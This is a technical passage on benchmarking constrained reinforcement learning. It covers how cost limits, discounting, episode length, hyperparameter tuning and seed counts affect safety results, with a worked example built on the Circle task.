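Tomilin and colleagues label level 1 "1.0×" and call it the baseline. The numbers match Safety-Gymnasium's, so level 1 is apparently half of PPO's top speed and level 3 a quarter of that top speed.

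Basing the threshold on an unconstrained agent makes the constraint likely to bind and gives different bodies a roughly similar challenge. But it doesn't measure safety, because a speed above half of a robot's maximum is not necessarily dangerous. The alternative is to use an outside standard, but this can be unworkable in the simulator. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this problem in a driving environment built from recordings of German motorways. A speed limit close to those in most countries would have been ideal, but the recorded stretches had no limit. In many scenarios the simulated car started out faster than 35 metres per second, so it was in violation before the policy could act. A safe following distance of 60 metres, based on the usual two-second gap, proved too hard for PPO-Lagrangian. The benchmark therefore bases its thresholds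 on how PPO and PPO-Lagrangian performed.

Setting the constraint by what current algorithms can achieve makes a benchmark usable, but it also makes the definition of safe behaviour depend on those algorithms. Designers who do this should also report the outside standard, so that readers can see how far the benchmark's constraint departs from it.

### Testing more than one limit

A result at one limit shows little about results at another. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35 and found that it adapted to each limit in every environment. The reward fell much more when they lowered the limit from 25 to 15 than it rose when they raised the limit from 25 to 35.

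The three policies in the first section show why this pattern is to be expected. The timid policy had a return of 10 and a cost of 2, the detour 22 and 24, and the direct policy 30 and 60. Suppose the agent can pick one of them at random at the start of each episode. Under an average constraint, the best mixtures are:

| Limit | Best mixture | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 41% timid, 59% detour | 17.1 |
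| 25 | 97% detour, 3% direct | 22.2 |
| 35 | 69% detour, 31% direct | 24.4 |

Tightening the limit by 10 lowers the return by 5.1, and loosening it by 10 raises the return by 2.2. An agent first incurs cost where it brings the most reward, so later units of cost add less. Each extra unit adds 0.55 to the return up to a cost of 24, and 0.22 beyond that. The detour won under a fixed penalty when the weight on cost was between these same two values, because the right weight equals the return that one more unit of cost would add.

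A sweep can also reveal a limit that does not bind. In CRAX's level 1 Height task, unconstrained PPO had a cost of 20.2, so it already meets a limit of 25 but not a limit of 15. The sweep covered only one algorithm, however, so it does not show whether the ranking of algorithms changes with the limit. Repeating it with FOCOPS and P3O, which had the most wins at a limit of 25, would help test this.

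In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) tested each agent under many cost limits. The agents adapt to a new task without changing their parameters, using the record of earlier episodes as input. For each test task, the researchers ran 15 trials of several episodes and drew each trial's cost budget at random from a set range. They compared Safe AD, which receives the remaining budget as an input, with A-Lag, which also weights predicted cost and raises that weight after an episode goes over budget.

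When budgets vary, the average cost is a poor measure of safety. An agent with a cost of 20 under a budget of 5 and again under a budget of 45 has an average cost below the average budget, yet it broke one of the two. Kwon and colleagues therefore also measured how often each agent went over budget, and by how much. The two measures disagreed in the locomotion tasks, where the agents had to respect a hidden speed limit:

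| Task | Agent | Episodes over budget | Average excess in those episodes | Average excess over all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 12.3% | about 20 | about 2.5 |
| HalfCheetah | A-Lag | 15.8% | about 13 | about 2.0 |
| Ant | Safe AD | 35.6% | about 6 | about 2.2 |
| Ant | A-Lag | 18.4% | about 12 | about 2.2 |

In HalfCheetah, A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD but exceeded its budget more often. In Ant, A-Lag exceeded its budget about half as often as Safe AD, but by twice as much each time. Which agent is safer depends on whether the application needs few violations or small ones, so designers have to decide before the test which of these the constraint should limit.

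The same researchers tested whether agents need to train with varied budgets to respect them. In a grid world with a hidden goal and obstacles, training on a single budget lowered both agents' returns and raised their costs. Of the other four tasks, HalfCheetah was the only one where varied budgets improved both return and cost for both agents. With three seeds per model, this is limited evidence that an agent trained on one budget will handle others badly.

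### Discounted costs

Many algorithms apply the limit to the discounted sum of costs described in the first section, while benchmarks usually report the plain sum. With $\gamma=0.99$, the gap between them depends on when the costs occur. Each of these agents is unsafe for exactly 25 of 1,000 steps:

| Unsafe steps | Plain sum | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|
| The first 25 | 25 | 22.2 |
| Spread evenly | 25 | 2.5 |
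| The last 25 | 25 | 0.001 |

An algorithm that applies a limit of 25 to the discounted sum enforces a much weaker requirement than the one the benchmark measures. An agent could be safe for the first 138 steps and unsafe for the other 862, and its discounted cost would still be just under 25.

A designer can convert a plain limit into a discounted one by multiplying it by

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{T(1-\gamma)},$$

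where $T$ is here the number of steps. For 1,000 steps this is about 0.1, so 25 becomes 2.5. The conversion is exact only if costs are spread evenly. An agent whose 25 unsafe steps all came first would meet the plain limit and exceed the converted one almost ninefold. A limit of zero avoids the problem, because a sum of costs that are never negative is zero under either rule only if every cost is zero.

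Some algorithms discount reward and cost differently. Simsir and colleagues discount only the reward in their problem definition. This keeps the constraint consistent with the benchmark but sacrifices a convenience. Wachi and colleagues point out that when both sums have the same discount factor, a Lagrangian method can combine reward and weighted cost into one signal and train on it as an ordinary reward. A paper should therefore report the discount factor for costs separately and state which sum its limit applies to.

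### Comparing methods with different limits

Simsir and colleagues compared their algorithm with several others on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. All the constrained methods had a cost limit of 25 except RESPO, which is designed for zero cost. The researchers disclose this difference and describe RESPO as a hard-safety baseline, but the comparison is still unequal.

With the mixtures above, a perfect algorithm with a limit of 25 would have an expected return of 22.2, and another with a limit of 2 would have an expected return of 10. The difference would come entirely from the limits. The second algorithm's lower cost would not show that it controlled cost better, because the first only had to keep its cost from exceeding 25.

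Giving every method a limit of zero creates a different imbalance. A standard Lagrangian method lowers its weight on cost only when cost is below the limit. Cost cannot be negative, so with a limit of zero the weight can rise but not fall. One bad stretch early in training can then leave the agent permanently too cautious. The algorithm of Simsir and colleagues divides by the limit in its update, so it could not run with a limit of zero without changes.

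A fairer approach is to train each adjustable method at several limits and plot its return against its measured cost. The designer can then compare a zero-cost method with the point on each curve that has the same cost. The plot will also show whether any other method gets that low.

### When the cost function is wrong

The first section raised the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour to the cost function, which can be wrong too. Chirra and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose reward can be as simple as travel time. But its cost function would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and the movements of everyone nearby, and people disagree about what counts as aggressive or risky.

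Benchmarks can hide such faults because they usually use the same cost function to train and evaluate the agent. In PointGoal1, a robot could knock the vase around for a whole episode and still have a cost of zero.

Ray and colleagues suggest that designers learn cost functions from human data. They also argue that dividing instructions into things to do and things not to do gives the learner useful structure, leaving it fewer possibilities to search. It should therefore need less data, and they expect the resulting agents to meet safety requirements more reliably. They offer both this and their idea that a learned cost carries over between tasks as conjectures. Chirra and colleagues have since shown that a cost function learned with one robot can train another with a different body without further feedback, but this doesn't show that costs transfer between tasks.

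The reply explains where better cost functions might come from, but a designer still has to check whether a given one is adequate, for example by recording harm that it leaves out, such as the force of each impact or how far the vases move. If the cost falls from 60 to 20 during training while the impacts get harder, the agent has learned to satisfy the constraint in a way the designer did not intend.

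## A worked example with the Circle task

Achiam and colleagues introduced the Circle task in 2017, and two short formulas define it. The agent earns reward for moving fast around a large circle and incurs a cost whenever it is outside a strip through the middle. Later benchmarks changed the body, the reward, the episode length and the constraint, so the task also shows how much each of these choices can affect a result.

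### The original scenario

The simplest agent is a point mass that moves on a plane, with two actions and nine observations. The plane is empty, and an episode lasts up to 65 steps. If the agent is at $(x,y)$ with velocity $v$, and the circle has radius $R$, the reward and cost are

$$r_t=\frac{v\cdot(-y,\,x)}{1+\big|\,\lVert(x,y)\rVert-R\,\big|},\qquad c_t=\mathbf{1}\big[\,|x|>x_{\text{lim}}\,\big].$$

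The vector $(-y,x)$ points counter-clockwise around the centre, and its length is the agent's distance from the centre. The numerator is therefore large when the agent moves fast in that direction while far from the centre, and negative when it moves clockwise. The denominator is 1 on the circle and grows by 1 for each unit of distance from it. The cost is 1 for every step the agent spends outside the region between two vertical boundaries, which do not physically block it.

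For the point mass, Achiam and colleagues set $R=15$, $x_{\text{lim}}=2.5$ and a cost limit of 5. Their paper uses $d$ for both the radius and the cost limit, so anyone copying the settings has to check which one it means.

Here are the reward and cost at three positions, for an agent with a speed of 1:

| Position | Velocity | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 15)$, top of the circle | $(-1, 0)$ | $15/1 = 15$ | 0 |
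| $(15, 0)$, right-hand edge of the circle | $(0, 1)$ | $15/1 = 15$ | 1 |
| $(2.5, 0)$, on a boundary, level with the centre | $(0, 1)$ | $2.5/13.5 = 0.19$ | 0 |

The first two positions earn the same reward, so an agent trained on reward alone has no reason to avoid the sides of the circle. At constant speed, the share of each lap that it spends outside the boundaries is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arccos\!\Big(\frac{x_{\text{lim}}}{R}\Big),$$

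which is 89 per cent here. The limit allows 5 steps out of 65, or 7.7 per cent.

### The best path within the constraint

According to Achiam and colleagues, the best constrained path replaces the parts of the circle outside the safe zone with straight lines. The agent crosses the top of the strip along the circle, goes down the left boundary, crosses the bottom along the circle and comes back up the right boundary. It earns a reward of 15 per unit of distance on the two arcs and only about 0.5 on the straight lines, which make up most of the route. With a limit of 5, it can also stay on the circle for a few steps beyond the boundaries.

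But the formula does not always favour this path. The agent could cross the top of the strip from right to left, drop to $y=12$, go back to the right and repeat. On the way back it moves clockwise and loses reward, but it is about 3 units inside the circle, so the larger denominator keeps the loss small. The table compares the three paths for an agent that covers one unit of distance per step and loses no time at corners.

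| Path | Length | Reward per lap | Average reward per step | Share of steps outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full circle | 94.2 | 1,414 | 15 | 89% |
| Both arcs, joined along the boundaries | 69.2 | 179 | 2.6 | 0% |
| Top arc, then back at $y=12$ | 15.6 | 67 | 4.3 | 0% |

The short loop earns about 65 per cent more reward per step than the intended path, although the agent never goes around the centre. A real body has to slow down for corners, and the short loop has far more of them per unit of distance, so the intended path may still be better for a heavy robot. A designer can tell which path a trained agent takes by recording its net angle around the centre, which grows by 360 degrees with each full lap and returns to zero after each short loop.

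### Changing the agent

Achiam and colleagues also ran the task with a four-legged Ant and a Humanoid, but they changed several other settings at the same time. Both robots had a circle of radius 10 and a limit of 10, with boundaries at 3 for Ant and 2.5 for Humanoid. Episodes lasted 500 steps for Ant and 1,000 for Humanoid, so if unsafe steps are simply added up, the limit allowed Ant to spend 2 per cent of its steps outside the boundaries and Humanoid 1 per cent. However, the paper defines its constraint with a discount factor of 0.995, and a discounted limit of 10 allows about 50 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode if they are spread evenly.

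The body did affect when the constraint started to matter. With PDO, Ant roughly satisfied its constraint until it learned to run, at about iteration 350, and then its cost spiked. A training run that ended before then would have made PDO look safer than it was.

Bullet-Safety-Gym offers a more controlled comparison, because Gronauer used a limit of 25 for all four bodies (Ball, Car, Drone and Ant). The agents move clockwise, which only reverses the sign of the reward formula. In *LOCU*, Lim and Yoo (2026) describe the suite's cost as 1 for each step outside the boundaries, which are at 6, and 0 otherwise. An example output in Gronauer's documentation also shows a cost of 1.0 for a single step. Dividing a published episode cost by the maximum episode length therefore gives the share of the episode spent outside the boundaries, assuming that episodes run to that length.

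| Agent | Steps per episode | Share of steps allowed outside | Unconstrained cost ÷ limit | Share of steps outside without constraint | Cost ÷ limit if the limit were 10% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 250 | 10% | 3.19 | 32% | 3.2 |
| Car | 500 | 5% | 5.49 | 27% | 2.7 |
| Drone | 500 | 5% | 5.10 | 26% | 2.6 |
| Ant | 1,000 | 2.5% | 11.8 | 30% | 3.0 |

Ant's constraint looks nearly four times as demanding as Ball's by the ratio of cost to limit. The difference comes from episode length, as in the Run task, and Ant spends a slightly smaller share of its steps outside the safe area than Ball does. If the limit were 10 per cent of steps for every body, the ratios would all lie between 2.6 and 3.2, and Ball's would be the highest.

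The shares are so similar because an agent that circles steadily spends the same fraction of each lap outside the boundaries, whatever its body. With boundaries at 6, an agent on a circle of radius 7 would spend 34 per cent of each lap outside. That is a little more than the measured shares, as expected if the agents need some time to reach the circle.

The constrained algorithms had the following returns, as a share of unconstrained TRPO's, with cost divided by the limit in brackets.

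| Algorithm | Ball | Car | Drone | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.96 (0.97) | 0.76 (0.89) | 0.75 (0.93) | 0.74 (0.97) |
| CPO | 0.72 (0.99) | 0.34 (0.97) | 0.43 (0.99) | 0.33 (0.98) |
| PDO | 0.87 (1.03) | 0.63 (0.91) | 0.80 (0.56) | 0.73 (0.92) |
| PCPO | 0.89 (0.93) | 0.71 (0.93) | 0.05 (0.93) | 0.42 (1.00) |

Every algorithm kept the largest share of TRPO's return with Ball. But Ball could also spend the largest share of its steps outside, so it may not be the easiest body to control safely. The only violation in the table, PDO's with Ball, amounts to less than one unsafe step per episode.

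Car and Drone are a fairer comparison because they have the same episode length and limit. TRPO-Lagrangian did equally well with both, PDO and CPO did better with Drone, and PCPO kept 71 per cent of the return with Car but only 5 per cent with Drone. So the body can matter a great deal, but its effect depends on the algorithm. The two still differ in other ways, since Drone trained for 64 million steps and Car for 16 million, and in Lim and Yoo's version of the reward only Drone gets a small bonus for staying in a valid flying state.

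A designer who wants to isolate the effect of the agent's body should set the limit as a fraction of episode length. At 10 per cent, the limits would be 25 unsafe steps for Ball, 50 for Car and Drone, and 100 for Ant. The designer would then have to retrain the algorithms, since how a policy behaves after learning to stay within 25 unsafe steps is little evidence of what the same algorithm would do with a limit of 100.

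### Changing the reward and the boundaries

Safety-Gymnasium's *Circle* task divides the reward by the agent's distance from the centre. At the top of a circle with radius 15, an agent with a speed of 1 earns 1 per step instead of 15. Returns from the versions with and without this division are therefore not comparable, even for identical movements.

The change also raises the relative reward for staying near the centre. In the original version, an agent at $(2.5, 0)$ earns 1.2 per cent of the reward available on the circle at the same speed, compared with 7.4 per cent after the division. An agent that makes small circles inside the safe zone therefore gives up less reward, which may make it harder for a cautious algorithm to discover the better path.

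Safety-Gymnasium's difficulty levels change the constraint but not the reward formula. Level 0 has no boundaries, level 1 has two and level 2 has four. As in the original, the agent can pass through them. Episodes last 500 steps. The agent starts facing a random direction at a random place near the centre, so it can satisfy the constraint by staying there.

The width of the safe zone also determines how much reward a safe agent can earn. In the original point-mass scenario, the intended path earns 17 per cent as much per step as the full circle. With a radius of 7 and boundaries at 6, the same kind of path would earn about 85 per cent. Earning 75 per cent of an unconstrained agent's return would therefore be impressive in the first scenario but leave room for improvement in the second.

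### Changing the constraint

Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, kept the point mass, the radius of 15 and the boundaries at 2.5, but raised the limit from 5 to 10. In a 65-step episode, this allowed the agent to be outside the boundaries for 15.4 per cent of its steps instead of 7.7 per cent.

Their method estimates the cost the agent has accumulated so far and the cost it will incur in the rest of the episode. If the total is over the limit, the method corrects the action. It respected the Circle constraint for most of training when combined with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but not when combined with PPO, even though the limit was twice the original. Some PPO runs ended with a good policy within the limit, while others got stuck above it.

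Lim and Yoo added constraints on speed. In addition to the boundary cost, the agent incurs a cost for each step above a maximum speed. This conflicts directly with the reward, which is proportional to speed. A harder version adds a third cost for each step below 60 per cent of the maximum. A motionless agent breaks this last constraint at every step, so the agent can no longer pass by standing still. Training therefore starts with the constraint violated, and the agent has to learn to move before it can satisfy all three.

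If two constraints on the same policy update require nearly the same change to the policy, the equations for the update become unstable. To address this, the LOCU algorithm leaves out constraints that cannot become active during the next small update and groups those that require nearly the same change. It then converts the remaining directions of change into perpendicular ones and solves for the update.

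With two constraints, LOCU met every limit with Ball, Car and Drone. It also had the highest return with Ball and Drone among the methods that met every limit. The PPO-Lagrangian variants failed to follow the circle reliably. Lim and Yoo also used Ball to test two ways of making the three-constraint version harder:

- **A higher minimum speed.** They raised the minimum as far as 80 per cent of the maximum, which leaves a narrower range of permitted speeds. LOCU's return fell by about 21 per cent, against 26 to 49 per cent for the other methods.
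- **More constraints of the same type.** They added further boundary and speed constraints, for a total of six and then nine. LOCU's return again fell by about 21 per cent, and the others' by 13 to 32 per cent.

LOCU satisfied all the constraints in both tests, while the other methods often broke some. In the second test, at least one competitor lost less reward than LOCU, but that is no advantage if the agent broke constraints to do it.

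In the second set of variants, which Lim and Yoo call redundant, only the extra boundaries are redundant. An agent that stays within 6 also stays within 6.5 and 7. The extra speed constraints raise the minimum from 60 to 70 per cent of the base speed limit and lower the maximum from 100 to 90 per cent, which halves the permitted range. Lim and Yoo acknowledge that these variants shrink the set of acceptable policies as well as adding similar constraints, so the drop in return does not measure the effect of redundancy alone. Their table also labels the original speed limits, which are the loosest, as the tightest constraint, so it is unclear which speed costs the results under that label describe.

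Lim and Yoo's experiment with Cassie, a two-legged robot, separates the two effects better. Cassie had to reach goals under six constraints covering balance, height, foot timing, speed, contact with hazards and energy use. They then added two looser copies of each, making 18 constraints without changing which behaviour was acceptable. LOCU maintained its return and satisfied all 18. In the last fifth of training, it needed only about five constraints per update on average.

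Other algorithms also compared differently on tasks with more constraints. SDAC, which also solves for an update that respects the constraints, matched LOCU on a simpler Cassie task with three constraints. On a task with six, it exceeded the balance and height limits by a factor of about 30. The second task also required reaching goals instead of following a commanded speed, so the number of constraints may not be the only cause.

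A Lagrangian method that works with one constraint can become hard to tune with three. On the three-constraint Ball task, Lim and Yoo tested 30 settings of the weight adjustment that Stooke and colleagues proposed, with five seeds each. Only a narrow range of settings kept cost fairly steady near its limits. A benchmark that reports a single setting could make the method look much better or worse than it is.

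### A specification sheet

The sheet below defines the point-mass scenario. Asterisks mark choices added for this example. The second limit comes from Satija and colleagues, and the remaining scenario settings come from Achiam and colleagues. A designer can adapt the sheet by keeping the items and replacing their entries.

| Part | Item | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Agent model | Body | Point mass in MuJoCo; record the version of the model file* |
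| | Actions | Two numbers, each clipped to the range −1 to 1* |
| | Observations | Nine numbers describing the agent's state |
| Environment | Arena | Empty plane; boundaries do not block the agent |
| | Starting state | At rest in the centre of the circle* |
| | Episode length | 65 steps, with no early termination* |
| | Disturbances | None* |
| Reward structure | Formula | The reward formula above, with $R=15$; counter-clockwise movement earns positive reward |
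| | Extra terms | No shaping, survival bonus or safety penalty |
| | Measure of success | Net counter-clockwise angle around the centre* |
| Target constraint | Cost function | 1 for each step with $x$ below −2.5 or above 2.5; otherwise 0 |
| | Form | Average episodic cost, without discounting* |
| | Cost limit | 5 (7.7% of steps); repeat with 10 (15.4%) |
| | When it applies | To the final policy; record cost during training as well* |
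| Checks before comparing algorithms* | Agent trained on reward alone | Its average cost must exceed the limit, or the constraint does not bind |
| | Policy that always outputs zero | Return 0, cost 0, angle 0; a constrained agent must do better than this |
| | Hand-written safe policy | Follow both arcs and the boundaries; record return, cost and angle |
| | Short loop at the top of the circle | Record its return; if it beats the hand-written policy, widen the safe zone or change the reward |

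## Testing whether the constraint is met

A specification sheet fixes the scenario but not the test. Two researchers can run the same algorithm on the same scenario and reach opposite verdicts, because one of them tuned it for longer, trained more seeds or counted the accidents during training. To avoid this, a designer should settle five steps in order:

1. Decide whether the limit applies during training or only to the final policy.
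2. Fix the tuning budget, which is the number of settings and training runs each algorithm gets.
3. Train several seeds with the chosen settings.
4. Evaluate each final policy on fresh episodes that played no part in training or tuning.
5. Compare the algorithms by a rule chosen in advance.

### Safety during training and at the end

Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety Gym differ on the first step. Gronauer judges only the final policy, with exploration noise switched off, and ignores whatever happened earlier. Ray and colleagues track three measures throughout training:

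- the average return per episode;
- the average cost per episode;
- the cost rate, which is the total cost so far divided by the number of training steps so far.

At the end of training, the first two measures describe the final policy, while the cost rate describes the whole run. Ray and colleagues argue that a measure of safety during training should count everything the agent did, not just its behaviour in separate test episodes.

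The cost rate has a simple relation to the cost limit. Let $C_i$ be the cost of training episode $i$ and $T_i$ its length, and let $\bar C$ and $\bar T$ be their averages over all training episodes. Then

$$\rho_c=\frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sum_i T_i}=\frac{\bar C}{\bar T}.$$

The average cost per training episode is within the limit $d$ exactly when $\rho_c\,\bar T\le d$, where $\rho_c$ is the cost rate (the average cost per step) and $\bar T$ is the mean episode length. Every episode in the Safety Gym experiments lasts 1,000 steps, so a limit of 25 corresponds to a cost rate of $25/1000=0.025$.

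Ray and colleagues chose a rate instead of a total so that readers can compare runs of different lengths. They count all cost, not just the excess over the limit, because equal amounts of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. They acknowledge a weakness, which is that a run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one. Tomilin and colleagues use a measure that does separate the two. If $\hat C_k$ is the episodic cost at the $k$-th of $K$ evenly spaced points in training, their cumulative violation is

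$$V=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\max(0,\;\hat C_k-d)}{d}.$$

Here are both measures for four invented runs with 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25:

| Cost per training episode | Cost rate | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 throughout | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0 and 50 in turn | 0.025 | 0.50 |
| 115 for the first tenth of training, then 15 | 0.025 | 0.36 |
| 5 throughout | 0.005 | 0 |

The first three runs have the same cost rate, but only the first stayed within the limit. The first and last runs have the same cumulative violation, but the first had five times as many unsafe steps. A benchmark meant to measure safety during training should report both cost rate and cumulative violation.

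A longer run can also lower the cost rate by averaging early accidents over more steps. Suppose an agent has a cost of 200 per episode for its first million steps and 20 after that. Its cost rate is 0.038 over 10 million steps, above the target of 0.025. Over 100 million steps it is 0.022, below the target, although the agent did the same harm in its first million steps. Ray and colleagues mention this problem for runs of very unequal length. It matters for their own suite because Doggo trained for ten times as many steps as Point and Car.

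An algorithm can meet the cost limit at the end of training but exceed it during much of training. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO-Lagrangian on speed-limit tasks with a cost limit of 25. The average final cost was within the limit on both Ant (22.5) and Walker2d (13.5). When they reran the algorithm to record its training in more detail, the cost was above the limit at 38.7 per cent of the logged updates with Ant and 41.7 per cent with Walker2d.

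In CRAX's easiest Velocity task, every method in the training analysis except FOCOPS exceeded the limit during training, but all of them satisfied it at the end. P3O, which had the most wins in CRAX, also had the highest cumulative violation in seven of the eight level 1 tasks. In Velocity, its cost exceeded the limit by more than 25 on average. PPO-PID violated the limit less than PPO-Lagrangian wherever either method violated it, but their similar final scores do not show this difference.

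Most of these algorithms are unsuitable for applications that require safety from the first step. Every algorithm that Gronauer tested violated constraints during training. Ray and colleagues explain that any method that learns without a model and stores no past experience must keep encountering danger to learn about it.

### Fixing the tuning budget

Every algorithm has settings that training does not adjust, such as learning rates. Gronauer found that no single configuration met the constraints well on every Bullet-Safety-Gym task, so each task needed a separate search for settings. He also found that constrained algorithms are more sensitive to their settings than unconstrained ones, because they need extra components to handle costs, and those components have their own settings.

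But the setting that matters most may be PPO's clip $\epsilon$, which does not involve cost directly. The clip limits how much an update can gain by changing the probability of an action. With $\epsilon=0.3$, an update gains nothing more from making an action likelier once it is 30 per cent more likely than before. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the limit is 10 per cent. Tomilin and colleagues varied the clip on the easiest version of Push with the Point robot, using three seeds and 300 million steps per setting. Each entry gives the reward, with the cost in brackets.

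| Algorithm | Clip 0.3 | Clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 (24.6) | 81.2 (24.9) |
| PPO-PID | 31.4 (25.2) | 81.4 (25.1) |
| P3O | 34.0 (25.3) | 82.1 (25.9) |
| FOCOPS (no clip) | 50.3 (24.2) | 50.3 (24.2) |

FOCOPS earned more reward than any of the other methods when they used a clip of 0.3, and less than any of them when they used 0.1. Tomilin and colleagues used 0.3 for their main results, so FOCOPS's win in Push reflects that choice as well as how it handles constraints. Changing one of FOCOPS's own settings also raised its reward from 52.8 to 71.2 in a separate sweep of 500 million steps.

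The clip barely affected cost in these runs. Across the whole sweep, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS mostly stayed near the limit whatever their settings, while their rewards varied widely. PPO-Sauté was much more sensitive to its settings, which include a discount on the remaining cost allowance. With the discount at 0.95, its costs were between 84 and 102 on the three tasks in the sweep. At 0.999 it was safe on all three, but its reward was slightly negative on two. Anyone who benchmarked it at only one of these values would draw a confident but misleading conclusion about the algorithm.

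A setting that works on one task can also fail on another. In October 2026, Simsir and colleagues reported that SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a learned weight on cost to Soft Actor-Critic, needs a very low policy learning rate on Safety-Gymnasium's Goal tasks. When they raised the rate from 0.000005 to 0.0003, the value they used for the same algorithm on the Circle and speed-limit tasks, the return in PointGoal1 fell to about zero. Anyone who used that higher rate on PointGoal1 might conclude that SAC-Lagrangian cannot do the task.

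The safest way to make a comparison fair is to give every algorithm the same number of configurations to try, seeds per configuration and training steps, and to publish these numbers. Simsir and colleagues tuned five settings of their own algorithm for each task, but started the other algorithms from published configurations and then adapted some of them. Uneven tuning like this can favour the new algorithm even when researchers take care over the baselines, as they did with SAC-Lagrangian.

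If the limit applies during training, it applies to the tuning runs too. Gronauer's search tried nine settings with four seeds each, which makes 36 training runs for each constrained algorithm in each environment. On a real robot, any of those runs could cause accidents, and the cost rate of the best run would leave out accidents in the other 35.

### Why the weight on cost is hard to tune

The learning rate $\alpha$ for the weight on cost deserves particular attention in Lagrangian methods. As long as the weight stays above zero, its value after $t$ updates is

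$$\lambda_t=\lambda_0+\alpha\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big).$$

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is what control engineers call an integral controller, which responds to the accumulated error. This is why the cost swung above and below the limit in the first section's example. After a run of violations, the weight stays raised until the cost has fallen below the limit by the same total amount, and the agent is too cautious in the meantime. A larger $\alpha$ makes the response faster but can make the swings bigger.

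If an agent's cost keeps swinging between 15 and 35 during training, whether it meets a limit of 25 depends on when training stops. A designer can check for this by choosing several points late in training in advance, evaluating the policy at each one, and reporting each cost as well as the average.

PPO-PID reduces the swings by adding terms for the current excess and its rate of change. Zhang and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on the size of these terms, and that good values rarely carry over to other tasks. Their alternative estimates the disturbances that change the cost and corrects for them. It also sets the first target at the agent's current cost and gradually tightens it towards the limit. The largest reductions they report are 74 per cent in how often the agent violates the constraint and 89 per cent in the size of the violations. They also derive a minimum value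 for one of the method's settings, but to calculate it a user would have to estimate how strongly the unknown disturbances respond to cost.

Yu and colleagues' method has no learning rate for the weight. For a fixed policy, the exact choice of weight is zero if the cost is below the limit and the maximum allowed value if it is above. The method smooths this jump and calculates the weight afresh from each batch of episodes. With Ant, it cut the share of logged updates above the limit from 38.7 to 6.7 per cent. Its weight changed about 11 times as much per update as PPO-Lagrangian's, so a steady weight is not evidence of a steady cost.

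It is still unclear how sensitive results are to the weight's learning rate. Simsir and colleagues found that the equivalent setting in their algorithm was the hardest to carry over between tasks, and their final values ranged from 0.002 to 0.12. Tomilin and colleagues found that the settings specific to safety had much less effect on reward than the ordinary ones. However, they varied PPO-Lagrangian's learning rate for the weight only tenfold, on three tasks, and trained for 500 million steps. Simsir and colleagues trained for between 1 and 3 million steps, which gives a slowly changing weight less time to adjust.

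### Choosing the best setting on the reported runs

After the search, researchers usually report the best setting. Gronauer's scores, for example, come from the same four runs used to choose the setting. This makes results look better than they are, because the winning setting scored highest partly by luck.

Suppose all nine settings have a true average cost of 27, so none of them meets a limit of 25. With four seeds, say the measured average has a standard error of 3, meaning that it typically misses the true value by about that much. Each setting then has about a 25 per cent chance of measuring 25 or less. The chance that at least one of the nine does so is

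$$1-(1-0.25)^9\approx 0.93.$$

The search would therefore almost always produce a setting that appears to satisfy the constraint. If the designer retrained that setting with new seeds, it would have only a 25 per cent chance of passing.

Returns have the same problem. If nine settings all have a true return of 20 and a standard error of 2, the highest measured return will average about 23. With two settings, it would average about 21. An algorithm tuned over more settings therefore looks better even if tuning does nothing for it. Gronauer gave each constrained algorithm nine settings, so the comparison among them is even, but their pass rates are probably too high. Of the 52 passing results in the tables of constrained algorithms, 28 had a cost between 90 and 100 per cent of the limit. A good constrained policy should fall in that range because it uses most of its allowance, but a policy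 whose true cost is slightly over the limit could also land there by luck.

The remedy is to separate choosing from reporting. The designer picks a setting using one group of seeds, fixes it, trains the agent again with that setting on new seeds, and reports only the new runs, whether or not they meet the constraint. The same applies to picking the best seed or the best checkpoint in a training run.

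Tomilin and colleagues avoided much of this bias by using shared default settings for their main results, even after the sweep had found better ones. The drawback, as seen in Push, is that a default may suit one algorithm and handicap another. Gronauer recommends evaluating new algorithms over a grid of settings and shows the learning curve for each, so readers can see whether an algorithm met the limit with most settings or only with a lucky one.

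### How many seeds to train

Training the same algorithm twice with different seeds can produce a competent policy once and a useless or dangerous one the next time. Suppose ten runs have a limit of 25. Seven end with a cost of 10 and three with a cost of 55. The average is

$$\frac{7\times 10+3\times 55}{10}=23.5,$$

so the algorithm passes on average, although three of its ten policies have more than twice the permitted cost. A report should therefore give the number of runs that met the limit as well as the mean. Even then, ten runs say little about how often training fails. With three failures out of ten, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent.

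More test episodes cannot make up for too few seeds. Suppose the designer tests each of the ten policies on 128 episodes and, for simplicity, every episode of a given policy has the same cost. The 1,280 episodes are not independent, because only ten training runs produced them, so the upper bound on the average cost should be calculated from the ten run averages. The 95 per cent upper bound is then 36, which is above the limit. Treating the episodes as independent would give 24.4, just inside the limit.

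Ray and colleagues' violation score partly deals with this, because they calculate it for each run before averaging, so a cautious run cannot offset a dangerous one. In the example, three runs exceed the limit by 30, which makes the average excess across all runs 9.

Published averages do sometimes conceal failed runs. Yu and colleagues report that SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 22.70 with Swimmer, a snake-like robot, over five seeds, and they mark it as meeting the limit of 25. The standard deviation is 32.10. Since costs $x_i$ cannot be negative, the largest of them must satisfy

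$$x_{\max}\;\ge\;\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i x_i}=\frac{4\times 32.10^2+5\times 22.70^2}{5\times 22.70}\approx 59.$$

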